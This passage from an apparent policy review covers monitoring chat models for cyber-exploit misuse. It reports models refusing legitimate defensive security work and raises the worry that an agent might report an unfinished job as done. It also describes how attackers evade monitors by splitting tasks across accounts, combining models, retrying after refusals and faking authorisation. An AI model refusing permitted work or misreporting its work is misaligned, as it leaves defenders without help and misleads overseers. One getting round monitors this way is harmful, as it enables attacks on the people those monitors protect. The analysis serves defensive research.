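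Anthropic paid people to try to get past both designs and obtain answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A breach counted as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight. The attackers found 13 such breaches in 695,000 attempts against the older pair of classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's breach rate was less than half that of the older pair, though two breaches are too few for a precise comparison. It also needed about 50 percent more computing.

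The researchers reduced this computation by running a simpler check first. The final version starts with a linear probe, which calculates a score as a weighted sum of numbers the chat model has already computed while writing, using learned weights. This adds almost no computation. If the score is high, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer. In a month of ordinary traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the classifier.

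| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk breaches per 1,000 attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The last system uses about one fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier uses alone. It would have refused 0.05 percent of all traffic. This is not a measured false-positive rate, because nobody checked every refusal, but even if every refusal was a mistake, that rate would be only about 0.05 percent.

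Build-up also complicated the probe's training, because a harmful exchange may start with a long harmless stretch but its training label applies to the whole exchange. If training had treated every word as equally harmful, the probe would have learned to flag harmless beginnings. The researchers therefore weighted the training towards the passages that the probe scored as most suspicious, which lets it score the beginning as harmless and change its score later. A monitor for exploits would need the same ability if its developer allowed demonstrations.

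None of these numbers can be applied directly to exploits. The attackers were disguising questions that were harmful from the start, while a user who improves an exploit step by step may have nothing to disguise. Ordinary traffic is also very different, since hardly anyone asks a chat model for something that resembles instructions for a nerve agent, but huge numbers of people ask for help with code that fails on a second computer. An exploit classifier is therefore likely to have a false-positive rate much higher than 0.05 percent. Length could also be a problem, because Cunningham and colleagues cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens in some comparisons, and a long programming session can easily exceed that.

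### Why rare misuse produces mostly false alarms

A false-positive rate of 1 percent sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare the harmful conversations are. Suppose a service handles one million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a catch rate of 90 percent. The monitor catches 90 of the harmful conversations. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 9,999. The share of alarms that are correct is

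90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9 percent.

Reviewing the false alarms alone would take a person about 830 hours at five minutes each. The next table repeats the calculation for other false-positive rates, including the 10 percent limit in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark and the 0.05 percent from Anthropic's classifiers.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
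|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | about 8% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 90 | about 15% |

At the benchmark's limit, only about one alarm in 1,100 would be correct. Pramod and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the monitors are ready for real traffic. The table also overstates how well the stricter settings would work, because it assumes a 90 percent catch rate throughout, and a higher threshold would usually lower the catch rate too.

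The figure of 100 harmful conversations in a million is invented, and developers don't publish the real one. If there were 1,000, about 8 percent of the conversations flagged by a monitor with a 1 percent false-positive rate would be harmful, instead of 0.9 percent.

Existing benchmarks are also too small to measure the low false-positive rates that matter. Pramod and colleagues calculated false-positive rates for split tasks on 525 harmless conversations, so a single false alarm is a rate of 0.19 percent. A monitor with no false alarms on that set could still have a true rate of 0.1 percent, or several times that. Measuring such low rates takes many thousands of harmless conversations, which mostly have to come from real traffic, as Anthropic used for its classifiers.

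A developer can raise the share of correct alarms by using a filter that takes little compute to select conversations that involve exploits, then running the monitor only on those. Suppose the filter selects 10,000 of the million conversations and misses none of the 100 harmful ones. If the monitor still has a 1 percent false-positive rate, it raises 99 false alarms and 90 correct ones, so nearly half its alarms are correct. But the remaining harmless conversations now come largely from people who work on exploits professionally, whom a monitor is most likely to mistake for attackers. If it wrongly flags 10 percent of these conversations, it raises 990 false alarms, and the share of correct ones falls to about 8 percent. Long legitimate projects also give the monitor more chances to be wrong.

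Whether 8 percent is acceptable depends on what the service does after an alarm. Closing accounts on that basis would be a poor choice, since eleven of every twelve people affected would have done nothing wrong. It would be much better to have a slower, more expensive monitor check the conversation again, as Anthropic's two-stage system does with exchanges its probe flags.

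## What if the requests are spread over accounts and providers?

If a user opens a new conversation for every request, as ScopeCreep's actor did by signing up again each time, a conversation-level monitor can't combine the requests and has no more information than a per-message check. This matters less if the user pastes in the whole exploit, but research on spread-out requests is mostly about fragments that don't show what the answer is for.

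A stateful defence tries to restore the missing history. It has to store information from earlier conversations, such as the requests and a suspicion score for each. It then has to link each new request to the right stored ones, perhaps because they came from the same account or concern the same program, and judge whether the linked requests serve a harmful goal together. Linking is the hardest part, because the service will miss an attack if it splits one attacker's requests into several groups, and may mistake strangers for an attacker if it groups their requests together.

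### One record for each account

The simplest way to link requests is by account. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested this with a new set of questions. Older test questions were unsuitable because either a weak model without safeguards could answer them, so an attacker had no reason to use a stronger one, or the stronger models didn't refuse them. The researchers therefore had a model generate thousands of questions and kept those that weak models usually got wrong, that several strong models answered the same way, and that a safety-trained Claude model refused. About one in a hundred met these criteria, leaving 50 questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity.

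GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent of the biology questions correctly when asked directly. A weak model that broke each question into harmless-looking parts and combined GPT-5's answers got 50.6 percent right. The questions were multiple-choice, so an attacker could get some right by guessing. The gain was smaller for cybersecurity, partly because models refused fewer of those questions when asked directly.

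Brown and colleagues first tried a defence that reads each user's most recent requests, but it failed when harmless requests pushed the revealing ones out of the record. Their better version keeps up to 30 requests per user that a classifier rates most suspicious, however old they are. A language model reads this list whenever a new request arrives. The researchers measured the chance that a detector scores a harmful case above a harmless one; random guessing would give 0.5. For Llama-3-70B, this rose from 0.71 when it judged single requests to 0.86 when it judged the list. For a smaller classifier that the researchers had trained on such attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Both still raised many more false alarms when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history.

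This kind of list may work poorly against exploit hardening. The classifier would probably keep a question about getting past security products, but it would tend to drop requests to make a program more reliable, because they don't look suspicious individually. The defence also assumes that the service can trace a person's requests to one account. Brown and colleagues reply that opening new accounts takes effort and sometimes requires a new means of payment, and that frequent switching may itself look odd. These are fair points, but the actor in ScopeCreep managed to switch accounts using temporary email addresses.

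### Comparing requests across accounts

A service can also link requests by their content, regardless of account. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, an ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. Software then converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and adds the request to the nearest cluster of earlier ones. If the request is suspicious enough by itself, or its cluster has collected several moderately suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads the evidence together and decides whether to refuse. This step is slow but rare, so it adds hardly any delay for about 99 percent of traffic.

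The researchers tested the monitor on hacking-contest tasks that AI agents had divided among several accounts. They hid these attacks in ordinary coding and web-browsing traffic, and counted an attack as caught if the service refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
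| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clusters across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clusters across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The clusters help somewhat, but both monitors caught less when harmful conversations were rarer. On a large chat service, such conversations are probably much rarer than one in a hundred.

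Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor also spent two months attacking it. The monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because people who were refused tended to try variants of the same request from other accounts. Someone hardening an exploit might leave a similar trail, since each version shares most of its code with the last. But determined testers could disguise the similarity between pieces, and the researchers don't claim to have solved the problem.

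Requests with the same purpose don't always resemble each other. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), Liao, Wang and colleagues give the example of a person building a robot, who might ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. They trained a small model to retrieve earlier requests that serve the same goal as a new one, even if the wording and topic differ. A second model then infers the likely goal from the new request and the retrieved ones.

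They tested the defence on reworded versions of the split-task requests from the earlier study of lightweight sequential monitors. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, it caught 49.5 percent of harmful cases when it retrieved one earlier request and 76.5 percent when it retrieved five. About nine in ten of its alarms were correct, though that share would be much lower in ordinary traffic, where harmful tasks are rare.

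Liao and colleagues also hid the requests among 50,000 real user messages. The retriever's top result came from the right task 95.7 percent of the time, so volume alone wasn't much of a problem. When the researchers added similar-looking requests from other tasks, the figure fell to 77.2 percent. Results for harmful tasks were below that average. In the hardest version of the test, the five retrievers they compared ranked a correct match first for only 51 to 62 percent of the harmful requests.

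### When honest users want the same pieces

Lookalikes are a bigger problem if honest people ask for exactly what the attacker needs. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) works out how well any defence could do in that case.

A *linkable group* is a set of requests that the service can connect through accounts, timing, network routes and similar clues. An *access coalition* is whoever ends up holding the answers. One attacker may control many groups that the service can't connect to each other, and combine the answers on a computer the service can't monitor. The attacker can also reword requests, add unrelated ones, and try again after a refusal.

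The defender in this model has every past request, exact labels for the linkable groups and unlimited computing power. It can even know which piece of a harmful task each answer would supply. It lacks only the knowledge of who will pool their answers with whom.

Suppose a harmful program needs three pieces, and three new accounts each ask for one. The accounts might belong to three strangers with ordinary projects or to one attacker. The requests, accounts and times are the same in both cases, so the service has to treat both the same way. A better classifier doesn't help, because it would get the same text. Sun and colleagues prove that this also holds for anything else the service computes from the requests, including the model's draft answers and internal states.

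The service can still stop the attacker by refusing everyone who asks for one of the pieces, and the cheapest piece to refuse is the one that the fewest honest people want. Say that 20 honest users ask for A, 30 for B and 50 for C. Refusing all requests for A stops the attack and turns away 20 honest users. If the service tosses a coin and refuses them only on heads, it stops the attack half the time and turns away 10 on average. In general, if the attacker tries each piece once, the lowest success rate that any defence can hold the attacker to is

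max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*),

where *B* is the number of honest requests the service is willing to refuse, on average, and *D* is the number it would have to refuse to stop every attack. To find *D*, take the least-wanted piece of each harmful task and add up the honest requests for those pieces. In the example *D* is 20, so a service willing to refuse 5 honest requests leaves the attacker a 75 percent chance.

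This formula assumes that the accounts give no hint about which request is the attacker's, but often they would. For example, most honest requests for A might come from a software company that asks every week from the same account, while the attacker's request comes from an account new to the service. The service could then refuse requests from new accounts and wrongly refuse the company only once, on its first request, in years of use. If honest users also come from new accounts, this rule refuses them as often as it refuses the attacker.

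In the researchers' test set, stopping every single-attempt attack meant refusing about 0.8 percent of honest requests for the same pieces when those requests came from stable, recognizable groups, and 17.5 percent when each honest project came from a new group. The text of the requests was the same in both cases. Across 800 random arrangements between these extremes, a service that refused newcomers, and could turn away at most 1 percent of honest requests, typically let about 80 percent of attacks through.

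Professional testers who work from long-standing accounts would be easy to recognize, which is one reason to check their identities, but a student who reports a single flaw and never returns would look much more like the attacker.

### What a second attempt does

Retries remove most of the advantage that recognizable groups provide. Suppose an attack needs four pieces and the service lets each request through half the time. An attacker who tries each piece once gets all four about 6 percent of the time. With five attempts at each piece, the attacker succeeds 88 percent of the time. In the favourable case of stable groups, a service that is allowed to refuse 1 percent of honest requests can stop every attacker who tries once. Sun and colleagues calculate that 37 percent of attackers succeed if they can try each piece twice, and 92 percent if they can try sixteen times.

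A refusal also gives the attacker more information than the service, because the attacker learns that one version of a request failed, while the service doesn't find out whether it stopped a criminal or a legitimate customer. In simulations, an automated attacker that learned only from which requests got through succeeded 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 47.2 percent for one that never adapted.

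The conclusion about retries depends partly on how we measure harm to honest users, who can also try again. If every refusal counts, each permitted retry makes the trade-off worse. Sun and colleagues also considered counting only the honest users whose every attempt fails. On that measure, retries leave the trade-off unchanged when nothing about an account helps distinguish attackers from honest users. But the service can then reduce attacks only by shutting out a proportionate number of honest users completely, which is worse for them than a single refusal.

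### The test on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues tested real defences as well as the ideal one. They began with 500 invented cybersecurity programming tasks and kept those that two commercial models refused when given the whole task, and that a smaller model with its refusals removed couldn't complete alone but could complete with a stronger model's answers to requests that looked acceptable. The main test set contains 91 tasks that need 365 pieces of code, which the researchers call operations. It also has 11,393 benign requests for the same operations. The researchers ran the code to check that the answers to these benign requests worked as well as the answers the attacker received.

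A defence passed if it refused at most 1 percent of those benign requests and at most 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. The table gives results for attackers who tried each piece once. The last two defences are unrealistic because they had information that no service would have.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Benign requests for the same pieces refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters across accounts | 100% | 0% |
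| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Record of which known pieces the service has released | 93.9% | 1.42% (over the limit) |
| Perfect recognition of pieces, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |
| Perfect recognition, plus knowledge of who pools answers | 0% | 0% |

Even a defence that knew exactly what every answcould be used for had to refuse more than a fifth of the honest requests. Keeping a separate record for each linkable group reduced those refusals to zero, but let through every attacker who used new identities. On families of tasks that the defences had not been tuned on, the running summary stopped nearly all attacks but refused 64.7 percent of the benign requests. No defence that stayed within both limits on those families stopped more than about 1 percent of attacks, and one retry defeated them all.

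The cluster monitor did much better in its own developers' test, but the two results are compatible. Its developers hid attacks among ordinary coding jobs, where few people would have wanted the same pieces as the attacker. Sun and colleagues filled their traffic with requests from people who did want those pieces, and they used an adapted version of the monitor whose threshold ended up blocking nothing. Real traffic is presumably somewhere in between. Nobody outside the companies knows how often honest users ask for such pieces, or from what kinds of accounts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their groupings are assumptions and their tasks are synthetic.

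Their result also applies only to pieces that a service should allow when it sees them alone. Generic networking code qualifies, but a nearly finished exploit doesn't, because the service can judge it without any history, even when it comes from a new account. So the result mainly rules out using requests alone to catch people with some skill, who can break an exploit into innocent fragments and put it back together. To stop them, the service needs other evidence, such as reliable identity or payment details, or it has to make new identities harder to create.

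### Other companies' models and open weights

A developer that could link all its own customers' requests still couldn't see what they ask other companies' models. The parts of a task may also need different kinds of help. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that an attacker could give the difficult but innocent part of a task to a strong, well-guarded model, and the easy but harmful part to a weak model that refuses less.

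In one test, Jones and colleagues asked for programs with a deliberately planted vulnerability. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded on 43 percent of 300 examples, while neither exceeded about 3 percent alone. GPT-4 judged the results, which is a weakness, and all these models are now old. But Claude had only written sound code for an ordinary programming problem, so it had nothing to refuse. The researchers concluded that testing models for misuse one at a time is inadequate.

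Better models may make such combinations more dangerous. Liao and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Let *R* be the chance that a model's answers to *k* acceptable questions add up to something harmful, and let *R*\* be the same chance for an ideal model that had learned the patterns in its training data perfectly. Then

|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2),

where Δ measures how far the real model's answers are from the ideal ones, on average. Suppose *k* is 5 and *R*\* is 60 percent. If Δ is 0.02, *R* must be at least 38 percent. If training improves the model until Δ is 0.002, *R* must be at least 53 percent. The formula doesn't prove that the risk rises with every improvement, only that the model's risk has less and less room to differ from the ideal model's. Where the training data lacks the ingredients for anything harmful, *R*\* is close to zero and a better model is no cause for alarm.

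Their experiments fit the idea. They trained small models on facts drawn from how-to instructions, but withheld the instructions, and found that larger models gave the missing instructions a higher probability. They then compared existing models on 600 harmful goals, changing only the model that answered the acceptable-looking questions. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, AI judges tended to rate the combined answers from larger models as more useful for the harmful goal. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19 percent of the questions, more than any other model, but the judges still rated its combined answers among the more useful. The judges sometimes disagreed, and no human experts checked their ratings.

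Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more basic limit on monitoring. Once the files are public, the developer can't watch how people use them, ban anyone or withdraw the model, and users can often train the refusals away. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that these models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

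The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The higher one comes from simulated company networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. No one was defending those networks. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it complied when they repeated the request.

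AISI warns that the gap may not stay this small, because the comparison doesn't show whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Its joint assessment with the US testing body CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), supports some caution. It found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model then about to become available for download, performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

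A stateful defence on a closed model is therefore useful mostly while that model is more capable than open ones. This can still be valuable, because a lead of a few months gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have equally capable help that nobody is monitoring. But if an open model can already make a particular exploit reliable, linking requests on a closed service will only catch people who haven't switched to the open model.

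### Records of what people asked

Stateful defences also reduce privacy for people who have nothing to do with exploits, because the service has to keep and search their earlier conversations, which may include questions about their illnesses, debts or employers. Liao and colleagues list consent, retention, access control and auditing among the problems a real system would have to solve. They also warn that a search might combine a user's unrelated questions into what looks like a harmful plan. Security researchers face a further risk, because their conversations may contain working demonstrations of unpatched flaws, and a long-term store of those would be very attractive to thieves.

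The records may often exist already. Liao and colleagues point out that chat services have begun to offer memory features that draw on earlier conversations. But a user who lets a service remember her favourite programming language hasn't obviously agreed to let it search her history for signs of crime.

Another reply is that the service can store less data. Brown and colleagues' defence stores at most 30 requests per user, and the cluster monitor keeps mainly suspicious ones. This makes the record much smaller, but it still contains the requests that people would least like a stranger to read, and much of it will be there by mistake. The service could store only scores or embeddings, but then these defences would lose their final step, in which a language model reads the earlier requests.

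Deleting records quickly is probably the best compromise for exploit hardening. Records kept for a few days would capture the requests of a user who improves an exploit over an afternoon, but a patient user can wait until the records are deleted. How long to keep them depends on how many attackers are patient, and there is no public evidence about that.

Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as a possible source of better evidence. A user could prove to the service, for instance, that she holds only one account, without revealing her name. If this worked, it would make new identities scarce while telling the service little about its users. The service would still need to store requests, and it would shut out people who can't get a credential.

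None of this works for customers whose data the service has promised not to keep. A monitor could still check each of their conversations as it happens, but it couldn't compare one with the next. Exempting these customers gives an attacker a reason to become one or to steal one's access, while keeping their data would break a promise to hospitals, law firms and others with good reasons for asking. Some of them could move to an open-weight model on their own computers. AISI counts private hosting among the real benefits of these models because no data goes back to the developer, but this also leaves the developer with nothing to monitor.

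## What does stricter checking cost legitimate security work?

Suppose the chain of four hundred dental surgeries hires a penetration tester, someone who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. She may need a reliable exploit that gets past the chain's alarms and runs at every site. A thief trying to steal the patients' records wants the same things, so both could send a chat model the same requests.

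Suppose also that a hundred users build such an exploit in a month, and that five of them are thieves. A monitor that recognises the build-up perfectly flags all hundred, and 95 of its alarms concern honest testers. In general, the odds that a user is an attacker after the monitor has read the conversation are

odds beforehand × (chance that an attacker would write this conversation ÷ chance that a tester would).

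If both kinds of user would write the same conversation, the fraction is 1, and the monitor can't use the history to determine which kind of user wrote it, no matter how much the history reveals about the code.

Real conversations with testers and attackers differ somewhat. A tester may mention a contract or paste in a list of the computers she is authorized to attack. But attackers can invent details like these, as the GTG-1002 operators did when they told Claude that they worked for security firms.

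Defenders who never build exploits can have similar trouble. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) points out that they routinely analyse malware, study exploits to determine the extent of the damage, and scan their own networks for flaws. They use the same technical language as attackers.

False-positive rates leave out some of the legitimate work that stricter checking blocks. Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block all penetration testing, so blocking the dental chain's tester doesn't count as a false positive. Blocking somebody who is cleaning up after a break-in would count as one, because Anthropic lists incident response as benign.

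### Refusals at a defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse requests from defenders. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies training data. They used 2,390 single-message conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems from professional attackers.

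The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests, or 291. Campbell's summary calls these outright refusals, but the paper's count also includes answers that deflected the request or gave only generic advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6 percent. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (here in the usual sense of making a system safer) | 43.8% |
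| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Requests that contained at least one of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5 percent of the time, 2.72 times the 11.2 percent rate for the rest. The two rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained any of the words, so around 250 of the 291 refusals must have gone to requests without them. This suggests that attack vocabulary alone doesn't explain most refusals, although the paper concludes that it drives them.

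Another of the paper's tests supports this. A program that used only the presence of attack words or a claim of authorisation to predict refusals did barely better than chance (0.57, where guessing scores 0.5). One that used an embedding of the whole request scored 0.83. The models seem to have reacted to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones, which avoiding a few words wouldn't necessarily remove.

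Saying that the work was authorised didn't help. Students who mentioned the competition or their defensive role were refused 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for the others. When the researchers had such requests rewritten without these claims, the rate fell to 13.7 percent, though the rewriting may have changed other things too, as it did in the one example the paper prints. Requests that contained both attack words and a claim of authorisation were refused 50 percent of the time, but that figure appears to rest on only about ten requests.

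Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to associate claims of authorisation with people trying to trick them. That would be reasonable, since attackers do make such claims and a model can't check them. But it still leaves an honest tester worse off for saying she is authorised.

The refusal rates are probably too high. The researchers detected refusals by searching the answers for certain phrases. On a sample of 200 answers, this method labelled 50 percent as refusals, while human judges labelled 35 percent, and the two agreed on 80 percent of the answers. The phrases include "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware could easily contain, so the rate for malware analysis may be especially inflated. Although every request came from an approved contest, at least one asked for an attack tool to train competitors with. Refusing that request wasn't obviously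 wrong, given the information available to the model.

All three models date from 2024, and the study covers only single messages from students. It doesn't show how refusals affect a professional over a long project, or whether refusals made any team lose. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusals with its score, but the paper reports no result.

### Complaints about newer models

The evidence about later models is mostly individual complaints. AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter on software security, describes asking Claude Code to explain a piece of malware that targeted Claude Code's users. The tool refused and linked to Anthropic's usage policy. The refusal came shortly before the release of Fable 5, and Anthropic lists taking malware apart as a benign use of that model.

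Fable 5's wide safety margin drew more complaints. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* described its filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. Asking "What is protein?" had triggered a switch to an older model, though the same question soon worked normally. That switch came from a biology filter, and filters may differ a lot between subjects. In a small test by a pseudonymous tester, seconds0, Fable 5 blocked all 15 school biology questions but none of the 15 on computer security. The test used exam questions, though, and a security professional is more likely to paste in code.

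According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic said in June that fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions fell back to the older model. That average includes people who use Fable 5 for letters or spreadsheets, so the rate among security staff could be far higher. The figure also predates the classifier that Anthropic added during the suspension, which flags harmless coding more often. Tech Jacks Solutions noted that no independent evaluation of the classifier existed at the time.

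*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's security research arm, Cisco Talos, describes a model refusing to help during an emergency. In July 2026, an OpenAI model being tested with its safeguards removed broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual commercial model to help investigate, but the model refused. The investigators got the analysis they needed from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, but switching to it delayed their response.

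Hugging Face could switch models because hosting open models is its business. Bianco argues that most organisations couldn't do so during a crisis, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback ready. His post is an opinion piece without refusal counts, and one incident can't show how common the problem is. But his advice holds even if the problem is rare, because a single refusal can do serious harm if it comes while an intruder is still in the network.

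### How false alarms add up over a project

A security project can involve dozens of requests, and each is another opportunity for a false alarm. Suppose a monitor has a 0.5 percent chance of wrongly interrupting each turn, independently of the others. The chance that a project of 40 turns gets through without interruption is 0.995 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 82 percent. The chance of at least one interruption is therefore

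1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18 percent.

| Chance of a false alarm per turn | 10 turns | 40 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 55% | 98% |

A long project could have a high chance of being interrupted even if a monitor's alarms were usually right. This problem is separate from the earlier one, that most alarms are false when misuse is rare.

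In practice, though, alarms aren't independent. A conversation-level monitor rereads the same history each turn, so a conversation that looked suspicious at turn 12 will probably still look suspicious at turn 13. Some subjects also attract far more refusals than others. In the competition data, Campbell and colleagues took the ten requests most similar to each refused request and found that the models had refused 32.7 percent of them, compared with 12.3 percent of the ten most similar to each answered request.

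When false alarms cluster, they affect fewer people but affect some of them much more. Suppose that one project in ten involves exploits and has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per turn, while the other nine have none. The developer still sees an average of 0.5 percent per turn, and about nine of a hundred 40-turn projects get interrupted instead of 18. But all nine are among the ten exploit projects, each of which has an 87 percent chance of interruption, so the service is nearly useless for exploit work.

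Clustering also makes rewording a request less useful, because the second attempt resembles the first. An AI agent working alone may not try rewording at all. Campbell and colleagues worry that an agent could be refused partway through securing a system, leave the system exposed and report the job as done, although they didn't test this.

### Verified access

Anyone can type a claim of authorisation, so it is weak evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore check some users before the conversation starts and relax the safeguards for those who pass. This practice, called verified access, provides information that even a long conversation history doesn't contain.

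In October 2026, Anthropic updated its *Cyber Verification Program*, replacing a single level of access with three tiers. The earlier access covered its Opus and Sonnet models. The new tiers also cover Mythos, a model line Anthropic once reserved for a few trusted organisations.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
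| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, imitating real attackers | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, it must state that it runs background checks on staff and controls their devices, among other precautions. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand, and give evidence of its skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews applications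 for Specialized Access together with the US government.

Every tier still blocks some work, including mass destruction of data, extortion, attacks that knock services offline, and any request with stated malicious intent. This list is shorter than the one for Fable 5 and doesn't include evading detection, which teams that imitate real attackers would often need to do. Cycode, a software security firm that joined the programme, reported that Anthropic would not adjust its blocks on prohibited uses. Anthropic may have relaxed this for the new tiers, but its description of them doesn't make that clear.

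Approved users also give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps their data to watch for misuse, and people review the conversations that automated checks flag. Organisations already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work. Approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems, so a firm that tests its clients' systems needs a second approval.

OpenAI's programme has a similar structure, with Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks. OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on several general models for Blue users, but they need Red to get relaxed safeguards on Astra. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most specialised model, requires a further approval. Approved users must still switch the access on, and they may not share it with customers. OpenAI's rules still forbid dual-use work done with malicious intent, without permission, or beyond what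 the permission covers.

Individuals who want Blue access must be adults with a paid plan. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they go through a government ID check and the kind of identity screening that banks use. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves the account's owner is signing in. Organisations describe their security work and the access they want. In its application form, OpenAI also asks them to agree to answer further questions after they get access. OpenAI doesn't promise to delete their data immediately, though some organisations have a separate arrangement for that.

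### Who gets left out

OpenAI and Anthropic both separate defensive work from offensive work, and the distinction is close to the one between a demonstration and a weapon. People working alone can normally apply only for defensive access. OpenAI lists developing proofs of concept under Red, its offensive tier, so the researcher with the calculator note can't apply on her own for the tier that covers it. She might do better at Anthropic, where Defense Access covers checking that a flaw is real. But exploit development belongs to Red Team Access, so it's unclear whether Defense Access covers writing the note.

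Small firms can qualify with some effort. Anthropic accepts a testing firm that has either a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, or one of a few industry memberships or accreditations. A firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year and employ two testers with recognised certificates, which rules out a new firm or a consultant working alone. The required precautions, such as company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic, are also much easier for a bank to take than for a three-person firm.

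These requirements keep Anthropic from accepting an attacker who has just registered a company. But certificates and company age are better evidence that an applicant is established than that it is honest, and some people who find and report flaws have neither certificates nor an established company.

Requiring identity documents excludes others. A researcher who publishes under a pseudonym may not want to give a company her passport and a selfie, especially if the same company stores her conversations about unrepaired flaws. Some people can't apply because OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. If an individual fails OpenAI's identity check, its support staff can't overturn the decision or explain the checks behind it.

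OpenAI also removed access from some individual Blue users who had already passed verification, after finding a technical fault in the process. It apologised and invited them to apply again, but didn't guarantee approval. It hasn't said on its help page how many people this affected.

Delays in getting approved are easier to plan for. Anthropic aims to review Defense Access applications in two days, and applicants for a higher tier can use a lower one they qualify for while they wait. High demand is pushing Red Team reviews past their two-week target. Such a delay inconveniences a tester whose contract starts on Monday, but it is much more serious for a company that first applies after discovering an intruder. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that some permitted work will trigger refusals even after approval. In OpenAI's August test, Blue access barely helped with advanced exploit requests.

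### Stolen and misused access

A verified account is also more useful to a thief than an ordinary one. The activist who developed a WordPress exploit with Claude's help ran the campaign on stolen API keys, and might have met fewer refusals with keys from an approved testing firm. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form for organisations that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

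Both companies have tightened their rules on credentials. OpenAI's physical keys make a stolen password useless by itself. Anthropic requires Defense Access users to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and plans to stop accepting such keys from 15 December 2026. Under the seven-day limit, a thief could still use a stolen key for several days, and the WordPress activist developed the exploit in one session. Capping Red Team Access at 75 people should also help, since fewer accounts are easier to protect and watch.

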